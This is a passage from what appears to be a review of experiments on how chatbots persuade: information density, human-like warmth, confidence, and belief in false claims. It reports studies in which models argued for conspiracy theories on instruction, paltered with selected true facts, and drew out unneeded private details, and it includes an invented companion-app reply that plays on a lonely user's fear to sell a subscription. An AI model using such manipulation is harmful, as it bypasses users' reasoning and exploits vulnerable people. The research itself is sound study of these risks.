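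### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down AI

If persuasion depends on the quantity of information, AI should beat even skilled humans, who type much more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments that tested this on 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI models used the information strategy in the three experiments on opinions.

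The AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters made more claims per conversation but did not clearly become more persuasive.

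In the most useful comparison for judging human-like design, one group of participants talked to an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. With the restriction, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, to the level of the coached debaters. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, even though it was less persuasive.

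The slower AI also gave people much less to read, so this doesn't show that seeming human makes a chatbot less persuasive. It does show that any gain from seeming human was too small to make up for the lost text. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by a little over half as much, so the restriction also affected the social side of the conversation.

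Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Each doubling of claims, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40, was associated with about the same gain in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for AI.

The findings do not show why chatbots persuade more when they make more claims. Each claim might add a little to the effect. Or a longer list might be more likely to include one claim that persuades the reader, in which case most of the others have no effect. People might also take the number of points as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. A reader persuaded this way has responded to an impression of expertise and has hardly been informed. The long, fast replies may also have left people less time to think of objections.

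In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation with an AI seems to have a small lasting effect on opinions.

### When the information prompt didn't help

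Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. Their two experiments, run in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants in the United States.

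On immigration, a chatbot arguing for the policy raised the share of people who supported it by 20.3 percentage points (pp), compared with 13.5 pp for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase had an effect of 13.6 pp. The video for that issue appeared as a blank page because of a technical fault, so Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted to 5.9 pp. These figures are changes in the share of people, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

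A video of a real person speaking was therefore less persuasive than a text chatbot. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so participants who chatted received more material and could also reply.

Chen and colleagues also reused Hackenburg's information prompt in the August experiment and tested an information prompt again in November. Information prompting gave no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade.

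| Model | Effect with plain instruction | Effect with information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The gains are small enough to be chance, but the losses are harder to dismiss, partly because they appeared in both experiments, which used different models.

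Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. The information prompt made models cite more sources and figures, but conversations where these were more prominent did not produce larger changes of opinion. Conversations in which the model urged people to do something, such as ringing a politician, did produce larger changes, and GPT-5 often urged action when given only the plain instruction.

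That analysis was exploratory, and a chatbot may suggest more actions to people who already agree with it. The result also doesn't directly contradict the earlier counts, because it uses a rating of how prominent the sources were rather than a count of claims. But it does undermine the idea that telling any model to use more facts will make it more persuasive. Hackenburg's 2.3 pp gain from the information prompt may be specific to the models of early 2025, and even the newest models Chen and colleagues tested are now about a year old.

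### Changing minds and getting signatures

Another limit of the information view is that it mainly concerns opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether facts help to produce action in the petition experiments, where effects on opinions and on signatures barely correlated. In the first of two experiments, information about the issue raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other instructions.

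The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points over the control group. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a version that could draw on all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. In both experiments, versions of the chatbot that left people feeling they had learned more also shifted opinions more, but they did not gain more signatures.

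A plausible explanation is that people who already support a cause have enough reasons but still need a nudge to act. A chatbot's manner could then matter more, since encouraging people and asking them for a commitment are social acts. But the petition experiments compared strategies, and none varied how human the chatbot seemed.

Facts about an action may work differently from facts about an issue. In the last of the experiments against human experts, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The experiment did not test an AI without those facts, so they may not explain the AI's larger effect. Participants also rated the AI well above the fundraisers at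 helping them plan to give. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### What a fair test of manner would need

Hackenburg's comparison of strategies doesn't isolate the effect of human-like cues, because all the chatbots conversed in fluent, natural language. If a fluent, friendly manner added 4 percentage points to every chatbot's persuasive effect, the information prompt would still come out ahead by the same margin, and the comparison wouldn't reveal those 4 points.

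Deep canvassing's poor result is similarly hard to interpret. A chatbot that spends its first few turns asking questions has fewer left for evidence, so the result may mean that listening doesn't persuade, or that it left less time for claims. Hackenburg and colleagues add that such techniques may work less well for an AI than for a person, for instance if people doubt that the AI has empathy.

Persuasion through information can also depend on trust. A claim can change someone's mind only if they believe it, and few people will check 25 claims during a short chat. In the experiments against human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If people can't judge the claims, they have to rely on something else, which could include a confident or friendly tone. A chatbot that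 persuades through information could therefore still depend on its manner to get that information accepted.

Payment is a complication here, as in the petition experiments. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could collect a fixed fee after two turns, yet they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have held some interest. The slowed-down AI seemed more human, but people talked to it for almost exactly as many turns as to the fast one, which is slight evidence that a human-like manner doesn't keep people talking longer.

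A direct test of this view could have two chatbots give the same twelve facts about rail fares, in the same order and at the same speed. One would introduce itself as Emma and chat warmly, while the other would list the facts plainly.

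## The view that human-like design can serve users

A third view is that natural conversation is a legitimate good and that only particular uses of it are wrong. Its defenders argue that conversation makes software usable for people who struggle with menus and forms, that warmth helps people disclose problems and keep up a health programme, and that a human-like style is not a lie when users know it is a convention. They can add that many users say they want more human-like AI. The claims about usability and warmth are factual, so experiments can test them.

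### People who struggle with forms

Bickmore, Utami and colleagues (2016) reported one of the clearer randomised trials in *Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents*. They asked 89 people, nearly all cancer patients, to find a clinical trial for an invented 70-year-old woman with breast cancer. About half used the US National Cancer Institute's ordinary search form. The others talked to an animated character that asked what they wanted and explained the results. Among people with low health literacy, 5 of 14 found a suitable trial through the character, and nobody did with the form. Across all participants, 43% succeeded with the character and 31% with the form, a difference that could be due to chance.

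Besides conversing, the character read text aloud, shortened the titles of trials and offered to explain hard words. Users picked their answers from a list instead of typing. A form with the same features might have worked nearly as well.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared several ways of asking 315 women in rural northern India ten questions, some about menstruation and contraception. On average, the women answered 46% of the questions in a paper interview, 51% on a web form and 74% over the phone with a plain automated voice. A slower, more respectful voice that reminded them they could skip questions raised this to 83%. Adding "hmm" and local forms of address raised it to 89%, but this gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

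Maurya did not assign the women at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of this. Reading difficulties can't fully explain it, because a local volunteer read the paper questions aloud. Some women may have found it easier to discuss contraception with a voice on the phone than with someone from the area.

Conversation doesn't suit every task. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people worked clearly faster with a chatbot than with a dashboard in only two of four tasks, and a chatbot user needs to know how to phrase a good question.

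### Warmth and health programmes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled eleven randomised trials and rated each chatbot's emotional responsiveness from its published description. In trials of highly responsive chatbots, users' odds of completing the programme were about three times those of the control group (odds ratio 3.03, plausible range 1.45 to 6.36). If half the control group finished, about three quarters of the chatbot group would. With less responsive chatbots, there was no clear difference (odds ratio 0.87).

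This compares different trials, not warm and cold versions of one chatbot. Chatbots that gave structured feedback had an even higher ratio, 4.62, and at least one trial counted towards both results, so the apparent benefit of warmth may come from good feedback. Finishing also doesn't necessarily mean recovering, and across all eleven trials the effect on depression was not distinguishable from zero.

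Individual trials can show better results. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes a trial with 83 students in which those who used a therapy chatbot did better on depression and anxiety than those given self-help reading, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. But a chatbot differs from a book in many ways besides warmth, so the trial doesn't show that warmth made the difference.

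The evidence is mixed on whether human-like design leads users to disclose more about themselves. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that people who talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks told it more over time and felt less lonely. But *From robots to chatbots* includes a study in which users told a counselling chatbot less when it had a visual human-like cue. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that some people disclose more to a computer than to a human during health screening. It may help them that the computer seems like a machine.

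Wang (2026) tested this more directly in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, giving 360 people an imaginary consumer dispute and one of three replies from an AI assistant. The replies gave the same legal advice but showed different amounts of empathy. Participants then wrote what else they would tell the assistant.

| Reply | Useful case facts, average number | Score for unnecessary private information | Mentioned family relationships |
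|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Mildly empathetic | 3.7 | 3.1 | 14% |
| Highly empathetic | 3.6 | 6.1 | 30% |

Empathetic replies got people to say more, but the extra details, about family and money, would not help their case. The warmest reply also invited people to share more background, so empathy may not explain the whole increase. A counsellor might want these details, and so might a company that sells data, but a legal assistant has no use for them.

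### When a convention is known

Defenders of human-like design argue that a chatbot's "happy to help" is no more a lie than "Yours faithfully" at the end of a letter, because everyone knows that the phrase promises nothing. The argument works best when users control the chatbot's manner themselves, since someone who has just made a chatbot livelier knows that the liveliness is a setting. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for eight aspects of a chatbot's personality. Participants valued the control, saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported greater trust.

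The women in Maurya's survey did not know that the voice was an AI. Maurya did not tell them or the health workers who helped design it, partly because explaining this properly might have required extra training. The survey therefore supports the usability argument in a case where the convention argument fails, and conversational interfaces are often meant to help people with little experience of AI.

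Some benefits of human-like design may depend on people mistaking the AI for a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after emotional conversations, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. If warmth worked just as well when people knew it was a convention, the label should have made no difference. The AI's replies also contained more self-disclosure than the humans' did, and an AI presumably has to invent what it discloses about itself.

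### Persuasion and manipulation

Defenders who hold that only particular uses of human-like design are wrong need a way to tell good uses from bad ones. They usually distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) write in *DeliberationBench* that influence respects people's autonomy when they change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse, and undermines their autonomy when it works through deception or by bypassing their ability to reason.

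Suppose Martin, a retired man who lives alone, pays £10 a month for a companion app and asks it whether to switch to the £96 yearly plan. The app might reply, "You've used the app every month this year. If you carry on, the yearly plan saves you £24, but you can't get a refund if you stop." Or it could say, "Nobody has rung you since Sunday. Take the yearly plan and you won't have to face the winter without me."

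Both replies favour the yearly plan. The first gives Martin a sum he can check and a reason to hesitate, and it would no longer be persuasive if the plan were a bad deal. The second plays on his fear of being alone, so it would be just as persuasive if the plan cost £200. It may still contain no false statements, since perhaps nobody has rung.

Appealing to loneliness isn't always manipulative. If Martin has said that he misses his sister, suggesting that he ring her treats his loneliness as a reason to do something about it. Tone doesn't separate the two replies either, because the first could be friendly and still be persuasion. But warmth matters because the second reply works only if Martin has grown attached to the app, and its human-like design probably helped to create that attachment.

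### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known case of a chatbot changing minds for the better is a 2024 study in *Science*, in which three psychologists reported that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing. The effects in their two experiments were large, 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and were still present two months later. The result surprised many researchers, who had thought such beliefs met psychological or social needs and would resist evidence.

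In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to see which mattered. Participants named a theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose initial belief averaged about 82.

| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief, in points |
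|---|---|
| Ran the normal dialogue, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Two further versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and neither made a clear difference. Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect, reducing it by about two thirds.

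This comes close to separating the effect of the AI's manner from the effect of its information. When instructed only to inform, the AI kept nearly all its evidence but built far less rapport, and belief fell as much as before. Without evidence, it built as much rapport as usual and told more stories, but the effect mostly disappeared. The number of facts seems to matter less than their relevance, since the short version made about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well.

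In the second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Most of the effect therefore didn't require a conversation. Costello and colleagues also cite a study in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI.

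The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so a friendly manner might still add two or three. And since the AI in the evidence-free version still told people that their theory was false, "evidence" here means a bundle of facts, sources and arguments, not any one of them. (A further study, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applies the method to theories that are still developing.)

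The dialogues give defenders of human-like design only partial support. They show that chatbots can change minds by giving reasons, with lasting results and without hiding their purpose, but little of the benefit comes from the chatbots seeming human.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

Conspiracy theories are a convenient case for judging a chatbot's influence because most of them are false. Questions such as whether to raise taxes or build nuclear plants have no agreed right answer. For such questions, Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in average opinion suggests how people's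 views would shift if they had time to consider the matter.

DeliberationBench compares how people's opinions change after deliberation with how they change after talking to a chatbot. If deliberation raised support for new nuclear plants and lowered support for cash grants, a chatbot scores well when its conversations move opinions in the same directions. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About three quarters of their 4,088 participants discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel.

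Opinions on both American politics and rules for chatbots did tend to move in the same direction as in the polls. The people who discussed travel showed no such pattern. The six models also had similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more enjoyable and compelling than others. This is another hint that a chatbot's manner affects opinions less than the content of what it says.

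However, deliberation in the original polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the chats did not clearly change it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural, because people can accept deliberation as a fair process without agreeing on where it should lead. But the benchmark measures where opinions end up. A chatbot that used guilt to push people towards the conclusions of a deliberative poll would score well, while one that gave them better information than the organisers had might score badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar results, and advise against training models to match the polls. They also did not instruct the models in their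 experiment to persuade anyone, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots that are meant to persuade.

### Whoever sets the goal

The main objection to this view is that the same features serve whoever sets the goal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version had about the same effects. In both experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

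Defenders can reply that this is a reason to control the goals chatbots are given, not to make them worse at conversation. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, roughly two thirds less than without that instruction, and it debunked them about as well as before. Correcting participants straight after the conversation also more than reversed the increase in belief. In a later experiment with newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, so users can't count on a model to refuse.

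Whoever wants to mislead people will often be the one writing the instructions, and can also easily leave out the instruction to be accurate. Even GPT-4o's mostly accurate arguments raised belief somewhat, apparently by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. A rule about accuracy would also do little to help Martin if it is true that nobody has rung him since Sunday.

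## Does a conversational writing style make false claims more believable?

Chatbots told to be accurate will still make some false claims, so it matters whether their style makes people more likely to believe those claims. Suppose a parent asks whether coffee stunts children's growth. One chatbot replies, "Yes, coffee stunts growth." Another replies, "Ooh, good question! I used to wonder about that too, and it definitely does." Both make the same false claim, but the second adds informal wording, the word "I", an invented past and an expression of certainty. If more parents believe the second reply, the style must be the reason. A chatbot can also seem human in writing by showing empathy, having a recognisable personality or pausing as if it were typing.

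### A health assistant that gave wrong answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested conversational style using only false answers. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked one sample question and received a wrong answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. They then rated the assistant's credibility.

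The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Liao and Sundar combined each style with four verification conditions:

- no way of checking the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a "verify" button that people had to click before they could continue
- the same kind of button, but optional

People found the more conversational assistant more credible, even though it was wrong. Liao and Sundar explain this by saying that the style suppresses a "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A patient who applies it might think "this is only a program, it can't understand my case" and discount the answer. On this account, a conversational reply makes that thought less likely, so the patient has one less reason to doubt the claim, though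 no new reason to believe it.

The shortcut also has a positive version, in which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. A human-like style could weaken that assumption too, which would lower trust. Which effect is stronger may depend on the question. Someone asking about a frightening symptom may want to feel understood, while precision may matter more to someone asking about compound interest.

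The explanation is less certain than the main result. Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random, but they could only measure the shortcut. People who already trusted the assistant for some other reason may also have thought better of machines. Neither the abstract nor McVerry's account gives the size of the effect, so the risk is hard to judge. A slight rise in a ridiculous claim's credibility could still leave almost everyone disbelieving it.

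The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked, but the button's effect is hard to judge in this group because people who already had doubts were probably more likely to click. The group in which everyone had to click avoids this problem.

Each participant received a single reply to a ready-made question, so "conversational" describes the wording of one message. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just believe all claims a little more.

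### The same answers, rewritten warmly

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. For the mirror question, the chatbot's correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and its wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another AI.

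Some people saw neutral answers and others saw warm ones. To keep the content the same, Yazan and colleagues produced the neutral answers first, then had a chatbot rewrite them. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, a warm style roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (odds ratio 2.05, plausible range about 1.1 to 3.9). If half of the people using the neutral chatbot accepted a wrong answer, about two thirds of those using the warm one would. This is the clearest evidence that a warm style alone can lead people to accept false claims, though the wide range means the effect could be very small.

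People seem to have agreed with the warm chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues present the effect as a problem with wrong answers in particular, but warmth raised the odds of agreement by almost as much when the chatbot was right (odds ratio 1.93). That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth did not clearly reduce the number of questions people got right. There were four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

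Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so a cold chatbot might have produced a larger difference. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Anderl and colleagues that tested a bigger contrast, between a conversation and static text such as a Wikipedia page. People found the information more credible in the conversation and were worse at spotting errors in it.

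### "I", informal wording and empathy

Some experiments test individual parts of a human-like style. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated information as more accurate and less risky when a language model called itself "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. This is weak evidence that removing the pronoun would protect users.

Informal wording may either raise or lower trust in a chatbot. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, cite research in which it made an adviser seem friendlier but less competent, which could matter in a field like finance. In their experiment, 1,256 people each used one of several versions of a financial chatbot. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like tended to trust it more, and through that trust they saw less risk in following its advice. But those who knew a lot about finance tended to see more risk when they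 saw the chatbot as more human-like.

These results don't show what would happen if a chatbot became more informal, because Reani and colleagues deliberately analysed how human-like each person found the chatbot, not which design they saw. People who readily trust software may also readily see it as human-like, whatever its wording.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) assigned different styles to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 short exchanges with it. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied how much it showed cognitive empathy, which is recognising what someone feels ("that sounds stressful"), and affective empathy, which is sharing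 the feeling ("my heart aches for you"). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

| Change from minimal to maximal | How human it seemed | How much people trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |

When researchers controlled the chatbot's style, warmth had the largest effect on how human it seemed, and competence had the largest effect on how much people trusted it. Affective empathy made it seem more human but did not make people trust it more. Raising warmth from medium to maximal made no clear difference to either rating, so a company that keeps making its chatbot friendlier may gain little trust.

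Competence had such a large effect partly because it changes the content of answers as well as their style. A chatbot told to seem incompetent will probably give worse answers, and people are right to trust those less. Each participant also saw all the combinations in turn, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone using one product. Kadambi and colleagues asked only for ratings, so nobody had to decide whether a particular claim was true.

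None of these experiments varied typing delay alone. The contest with expert debaters included a slowed-down AI, but its replies were also shorter, so the effect of the delay can't be separated from the effect of length.

### Sounding sure and giving details

A chatbot's apparent confidence is easier to study separately, because a few words can change it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans judge 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each statement from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI's response, and could then change their rating.

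The responses differed in detail and in confidence. A response with low detail had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while one with high detail had at least two of each. There were three levels of confidence. For the location of the 2016 Olympics, they would look something like this:

- low: "It might have been Rio de Janeiro."
- medium: "It was Rio de Janeiro."
- high: "It was undoubtedly Rio de Janeiro."

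A language model produced the low- and high-confidence versions by rewriting the medium one, with the content and level of detail kept the same.

On average, beliefs moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a low-confidence response, 15.6 after a medium-confidence one and 13.2 after a high-confidence one. Highly detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further and more than doubled the odds that someone switched sides, for instance from "probably false" to "probably true". Medium confidence doubled those odds compared with low confidence, but high confidence did not clearly raise them.

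Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed responses in a moderately confident tone change beliefs most. The "moderately confident" responses were plain statements without any hedging, which is how the model wrote by default, so the label is slightly misleading in suggesting a chatbot that admits to some doubt. The experiment therefore shows that hedging makes a response less persuasive and that words like "undoubtedly" don't make it more so. Detail and a plain tone each seem to have helped separately, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other.

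The AI was always right in the factual task. Wu and colleagues chose this so that accuracy wouldn't confuse the comparison, but the experiment therefore didn't test belief in false facts. They also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. These people had often gone against the AI, since following it would have given them a perfect score, so excluding them makes the AI look slightly more influential.

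Even so, the results suggest that hedging makes correct answers less persuasive. People moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials when it hedged, compared with 17.6% when it spoke plainly. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Hedging seems to lower belief in true and false answers alike. It helps users only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong, and a model that never hedges gives them no sign of which answers may be wrong.

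The effect of detail is hard to attribute to style, because sources and statistics are part of an answer's content. Their influence fits the view that chatbots persuade through information density, and it doesn't show that people respond to a human-like manner. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support, so a false answer might gain some credibility from the sources it cites.

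### Eight personalities asking for money

A chatbot's personality combines many of these cues. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people from Britain and the European Union each spent three minutes with Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

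The eight personalities did not differ clearly in how much money they raised. Of the three aspects, only attitude showed any sign of an effect. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and attitude explained about 1% of the variation in donations.

The personalities did change people's mood and their view of Alex. The pessimistic versions put people in a worse mood, and they scored 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Rational appeals raised perceived competence by 0.36 points. Submissive versions seemed slightly more benevolent than authoritative ones.

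People trust cheerful chatbots more, and people who trusted Alex more also gave more, about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. Yet the cheerful versions of Alex raised, if anything, less money. The correlation between trust and donations doesn't show that making Alex more likeable would raise more money, because someone who cares about wildlife may both warm to Alex and give generously. Asking people how they perceive a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

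Genç and colleagues varied content as well as style. They instructed the pessimistic versions of Alex to focus on loss and death, and the optimistic ones to focus on success stories. Rational versions used statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories. If the pessimistic versions did raise more money, it may have been because animals in danger seem to need it more, not because a pessimistic tone is more persuasive. The charity was fictional, so the researchers also told all eight versions to invent realistic data or stories, but didn't measure whether people believed them.

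People had trouble recognising some of Alex's intended personalities. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified Alex's attitude, but only 59% identified its level of authority. When Alex was optimistic and submissive, about one person in four recognised the submissiveness. This may be why authority had no effect on donations.

### Why a human-like style sometimes makes no difference

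The strongest evidence against an effect of conversational style comes from Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, such as a pseudoscientific one. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone, and whether they introduced it as an AI or as an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the tone nor the label made a clear difference.

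Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data fit a model without tone and label that many times better. This is less overwhelming than it sounds, because the simpler model left out six terms at once (tone, label and their combinations), which works out at odds of roughly nine to one for each. Judging by the margin of error on their other main comparison, they could have missed a difference of one or two points between the tones, but would almost certainly have detected one of five points. A small effect of style is still possible, as it was when Costello and colleagues removed most of the AI's rapport.

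Other studies, including one covering ten countries, also find that human-like cues don't reliably increase trust. Differences in what each experiment varied and measured help reconcile these findings with those of Liao and Sundar.

| Experiment | Did the style vary separately from the content? | Were the claims false? | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | Yes, by design | Yes, all of them | Rate a health assistant's credibility |
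| Yazan and colleagues | Yes, for the answers first shown | Half of them | Choose an answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes for confidence, no for detail | No, in the factual task | Rate a statement before and after |
| Boissin and colleagues | Partly, since the AI wrote each reply afresh | The AI argued against doubtful beliefs | Rate a belief of their own |
| Kadambi and colleagues | No | Not tested | Rate the chatbot |
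| Genç and colleagues | No | Partly invented, but belief not tested | Divide up virtual money |

People's existing beliefs probably matter. Boissin's participants were already fairly sure of a belief, and the evidence they received addressed their own reasons for holding it. Few of Yazan's participants can have had firm views about which animal first recognised itself in a mirror, so a friendly tone could more easily sway them. Wu's results fit this explanation, since differences in tone and detail had larger effects on people who were already unsure.

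The stakes may matter too. A wrong answer cost Yazan's participants ten pence, and Liao and Sundar's participants had no reason to act on what the health assistant told them. A patient choosing a cancer treatment has far more reason to check the answer, but may also be frightened and eager to hear good news. These experiments don't show which tendency would be stronger. The chatbots also knew almost nothing about their users, and warmth may work differently when combined with personal details, as other researchers have tested.

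"Human-like" also meant something different in each experiment, from a more conversational reply in one to emojis and praise in another and a change of tone over two rounds of argument in a third. A style can make a chatbot seem friendlier without making it seem more competent, and Kadambi's results suggest that competence matters more for trust. If a cue makes a chatbot seem friendlier but less professional, its effects on trust may cancel out.

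Style might also matter more for false claims than for true ones, because false claims may have little else to support them. That would explain why tone made no difference to the debunking in Boissin's study but did help the false health advice in Liao and Sundar's. Yazan's experiment is the only one of these that directly compares true and false answers, and warmth helped both about equally. But with 199 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

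## Does a human-like voice make a chatbot more persuasive?

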